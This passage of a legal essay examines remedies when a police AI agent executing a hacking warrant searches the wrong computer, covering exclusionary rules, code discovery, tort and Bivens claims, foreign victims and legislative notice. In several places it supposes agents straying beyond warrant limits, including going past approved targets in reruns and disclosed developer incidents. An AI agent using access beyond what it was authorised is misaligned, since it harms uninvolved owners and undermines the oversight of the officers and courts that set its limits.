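*Herring v. United States* (2009) is probably the nearest precedent. Police in Alabama arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database wrongly listed a warrant for him, and they found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence because the mistake was an isolated act of negligence, but suggested that it would exclude evidence if police had been reckless in keeping the database. On that reasoning, a court would admit evidence found through a single error by a well-tested agent behind a gateway. The argument for admitting it would be much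 weaker if an officer had given an agent unrestricted commands and merely told it to stay within the warrant, especially after the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Officers can also make a reasonable mistake about the place they search. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), Baltimore police had a warrant for a third-floor apartment, did not realise that the floor contained two, and searched the wrong one. The Supreme Court upheld the search, but said that the officers had to stop as soon as they learned of the mistake. The agent's log could therefore be the defendant's best evidence. If the agent logged an address that showed it was on the wrong computer before it copied the files, the prosecution would have to argue that the mistake lasted until an officer read the entry.

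However, a defendant can object only to a violation of their own rights. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), investigators had arranged for someone to take a Bahamian banker's briefcase and had photographed the papers inside. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the resulting evidence against one of the bank's customers. If an agent strays into a stranger's server and finds evidence against a gang member, the gang member usually cannot have it excluded. The stranger could object but faces no charges. Excluding evidence therefore does little to deter the kind of mistake an agent is most likely to make.

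### Seeing the code

To show that the search went wrong, a defendant needs to know how the tool worked. *Government Hacking* divides police malware into four stages: getting the code to the target, exploiting a flaw, running the search and reporting the results. In the Playpen cases, the government was willing to show defence experts the code that collected the data, but not the exploit that got it past the browser's defences.

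Judges disagreed about whether the FBI had to disclose all of the code it used to search defendants' computers. In *United States v. Michaud*, a federal judge in Tacoma ordered the FBI to disclose the rest of the code and excluded the evidence when it refused. In March 2017 the Justice Department dropped the charges instead of revealing the exploit. In *United States v. Matish*, a judge in Virginia refused a similar request because the defendant had not shown why he needed the exploit. The government can also invoke the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge replace secret material with a summary. A court allowed this in 2001 for a program that recorded a mobster's keystrokes.

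For an AI agent, the equivalent of the code is spread over several things. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are the most secret and probably the least useful, because an expert could not read them to find out why the agent opened one folder and not another. The defence would learn much more from the agent's instructions, its list of permitted machines and the log of its commands. The most informative step would be to rerun the same version from the same point, as Anthropic did when it found that its research model's decision to stop was unusual. If the agent went beyond the warrant in 30 of 100 reruns, the officers would find it hard to argue that its behaviour was a rare accident.

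Defendants may have trouble getting access to the AI model that carried out the search. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers material in the government's possession, custody or control, and a commercial model usually stays on the developer's servers. A defendant would then need a subpoena to the developer, which courts grant only for specific evidence that is relevant and likely to be admissible. The developer may also have retired the model by the time of the trial. The robbery in *Chatrie* was in 2019, and the case was still undecided seven years later. Police could avoid these problems with a contract that requires the developer to preserve the version they used and let a defence expert run it under a court's confidentiality order.

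### Suing the US government

People who face no charges need a different remedy. The best guide to what they can expect when an AI agent searches the wrong computer is a case about a raid on the wrong house. Before dawn on October 18, 2017, an FBI SWAT team broke into Trina Martin's house in Atlanta, pointed guns at her and her partner, and then realised the mistake. The suspect lived nearby, and the team leader said his personal GPS device had led him to the wrong address.

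Martin's family sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs federal employees commit at work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), the main obstacle is an exception for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement or choice. In 2025 the Supreme Court revived the suit but did not decide whether the exception covers wrong-house raids. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion quoted by SCOTUSblog, found it hard to see how using a personal GPS device and not checking the house number involved the kind of policy judgement the exception protects.

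At a March 2026 hearing about an FBI raid on an Atlanta family, the government's lawyer said that the FBI had no policy telling officers how to identify the address in a warrant. Judge Adalberto Jordan replied, "That doesn't seem policy-based to me," according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘It’s very hard.’ FBI raid on Atlanta family stumps federal judge* (2026). On October 7, his court ruled that its own precedents shielded the government from trial. But the judges urged the full court to reconsider those precedents, as ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026) reported, and the family's lawyer plans to ask for that review.

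An AI agent could make the exception easier for the government to use. Jordan suggested at the hearing that some decisions on the ground fall outside the exception even though they involve choice. When an agent conducts the search, software makes those decisions, and the ones left to people, such as which agent to buy and how much freedom to give it, look much more like policy. The person whose computer the agent damaged would have to show that an employee was negligent, but the most obvious employees to blame would have made the type of decision that the exception protects.

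The discretionary function exception does not protect employees who break a specific mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). This gives agencies a reason not to write such rules, and the FBI's lack of a policy on addresses was part of the government's defence. A judge can reduce this problem by putting the location check and the stop rule in the warrant. Officers who switched off the check would then have disobeyed a court order, which is hard to present as a policy choice.

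The Act also does not cover contractors, so an owner would have to sue a private firm separately. The owner must also prove a wrong under state law, and copying files without disrupting the computer may not be one. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic contact is not trespass unless it harms the computer or its use. An invasion of privacy claim may work better if the agent read personal files.

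### Suing the officers

The October ruling let the Martin family continue their case against the team leader, because a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. The claim is based on *Bivens* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal officers who had searched his home without a warrant. Since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), courts have had to reject almost any claim that differs meaningfully from the few the Supreme Court has already accepted. A claim against officers who broke down a door in Atlanta closely resembles *Bivens*, but a claim against an officer whose software opened the wrong laptop would probably be too different to proceed.

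State and local police are easier to sue, because Congress has expressly allowed claims against them in section 1983 of title 42. They still have qualified immunity, which protects officers unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. No appeals court has ruled on a police search by an AI agent, so the first victims may lose for lack of precedent.

An owner who mainly wants the police to give up the data is better off using Rule 41(g), which lets anyone whose property the government unlawfully searched and seized ask a court for its return. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), investigators had grounds to seize ten baseball players' drug-test results but also took those of hundreds of others. The Ninth Circuit upheld orders making the government return the other players' records. The owner of a computer that an agent entered by mistake could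 likewise ask a court to make the police delete their copies.

### People outside the United States

Most of these remedies are unavailable when the computer is abroad and its owner is not American. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US and Mexican officers had searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without an American warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in a foreign country when he had no voluntary attachment to the United States. A Romanian normally has no constitutional right that a US court will enforce if an American agent enters his server in Romania. An American citizen with a server there does, although appeals courts have held that officers abroad must act reasonably but do not need a warrant.

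A suit for damages also fails. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes every injury suffered in a foreign country, even if officials planned the act in the United States. If an officer in Ohio runs an agent that wrecks a computer in Bucharest, the damage fits that exclusion closely. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Court also refused to allow a *Bivens* claim by the parents of a Mexican boy whom a US border officer had shot across the border.

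European law is more generous. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), two men living outside Britain complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their communications. The European Court of Human Rights held that any interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies collected and searched the data, so Britain was responsible for it. A government could argue that breaking into a computer abroad is different from interception, but that distinction would be difficult to draw if police copied the files to a server in Britain and read them there.

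When the location stays unknown, a defendant has to decide whether to claim the computer. Ross Ulbricht, whom a US jury later convicted of running Silk Road, challenged the search of the site's server in Iceland. The judge rejected the challenge in 2014 because Ulbricht had not stated a privacy interest in the server. Under *Simmons v. United States* (1968), prosecutors generally cannot use such a statement to prove guilt at trial, but few defendants want to make one. If the government doesn't know where the computer is, the defendant may also have to reveal its location to show that *Verdugo-Urquidez* doesn't apply. It would be fairer for courts to treat the computer as American unless the government proves otherwise, since the government chose to search without knowing the location.

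### What another state can demand

A state whose territory an agent entered can protest without going to court. If the search broke international law and is attributable to the state that sent the agent, the Articles on State Responsibility also entitle the injured state to demand that the conduct stop, ask for assurances that it will not happen again, and claim reparation. Reparation might mean deleting the copies of a database, and for a broken server it would mean paying for the damage. If there was no material damage, the state may get only an acknowledgement or apology. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters, and treated that declaration as sufficient satisfaction.

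Few disputes between states over these searches reach a court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. A state that objects to a search is more likely to slow its cooperation on other cases, which can hinder police who need its help to seize servers.

A state can also prosecute the officers, as Russia tried to do after the FBI downloaded data from Russian servers in 2000. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, most of them CIA officers, in their absence for kidnapping a cleric in Milan. Hacking is harder to prove. Germany's federal prosecutor investigated the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone and closed the case in 2015 for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. If an AI agent picked the computer, the prosecutor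 would also have difficulty proving that the officers intended to search it.

A state has to know who was responsible for a search before it can respond. Malik and colleagues note that under the *Tallinn Manual*, tracing an operation to a government's equipment is usually not enough to attribute it to that government. If the agent came in through Tor, the state may not have even that clue and may blame the country where the last relay is located.

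### Telling the legislature

Legislators can ask questions on behalf of people who never learn that an agent searched their computer. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify who authorised the system, its targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed proportionality. In closed session, the committee could question the officials who made that assessment, on the theory that a false story is harder to keep up under questioning than on paper. It would then publish a redacted finding.

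Six existing committees were scored on whether they have a legal right to secret material, can compel answers, can meet in private, can publish findings, and have a remit that covers cyber operations. Most scored well on several of these criteria, but at most one could lawfully receive the notice today.

| Committee | Legal right to secret material | What stands in the way of a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
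| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | They can receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations follow a separate route |
| India's defence committee | No | It has no right to operational briefings |
| Germany's parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it, but can refuse | It does not oversee the armed forces' cyber units |
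| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Australia's intelligence and security committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, including proposed ones |

The obstacles are mostly deliberate. Malik and colleagues think governments accepted outside access to secrets on condition that legislators would not second-guess operations under way. In the United States, the defence secretary must tell Congress within 48 hours about certain operations to kill or capture individuals, while military cyber operations are covered in a quarterly briefing. The proposal would have the government report each deployment separately. It borrows from Canada, where a minister can postpone a committee's review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends.

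The scores reflect the researchers' own reading of the statutes. Three copies of a language model, working separately, exactly matched only 53% of those scores, but they too found that one of the six committees could receive the notice. The paper's three case studies, Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, are better evidence that legislators are left out of cyber operations than that AI makes this worse, because none was carried out by an agent like those OpenAI tested.

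The proposal is aimed at military and intelligence operations and would largely exclude police searches under a warrant. A notice sent at the moment of authorisation would also be least informative when a server's location is hidden, because officials do not yet know which country it is in. They would need to send a second notice when the agent records the location or leaves its approved targets. For police, the Wiretap Act offers a simpler model. It requires judges and prosecutors to report wiretaps to the federal courts' administrative office, which publishes annual figures. A similar report on hacking warrants could include how many computers officers entered, how many proved to be abroad and how many owners they told.

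### When nobody finds out

A person who merely suspects a search usually cannot get an American court to look into it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that interception was certainly impending. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts complaints without proof and can examine the agencies' records itself. But if it finds nothing unlawful, it normally does not say whether there was a search.

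Rule 41 requires officers to give notice of a search, but this does not help the computer's owner if the officer never learns who the owner is. No foreign government will then know that it has a reason to protest. The record of the search stays sealed unless someone faces trial.

When police cannot identify the owners of computers their agent searched, they can let people come forward. After an international operation against the Emotet botnet in 2021, Dutch police set up a web page where people could check whether their email address was among the stolen data. A police force could publish a similar tool that used a harmless identifier the agent had recorded on each computer. The police would have to wait until the investigation was over, and owners would need to know that the tool existed. Meanwhile, an independent body could keep the log and periodically check whether new information had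 revealed a computer's location. If it had, the duty to tell the owner and the other state would start then, even if the criminal case had ended.

In the invented case, suppose the agent deletes a legitimate program from one of the 400 machines. If the owner is in Ohio, she can sue the United States, but she will have to overcome the discretionary function exception. If the database was wrong and she is in Toronto, the Tort Claims Act excludes her claim and the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect her, so she would depend on Canada to take up her complaint. In either place, she would first have to discover that a police agent had broken her computer, rather than the gang's malware or an ordinary fault.
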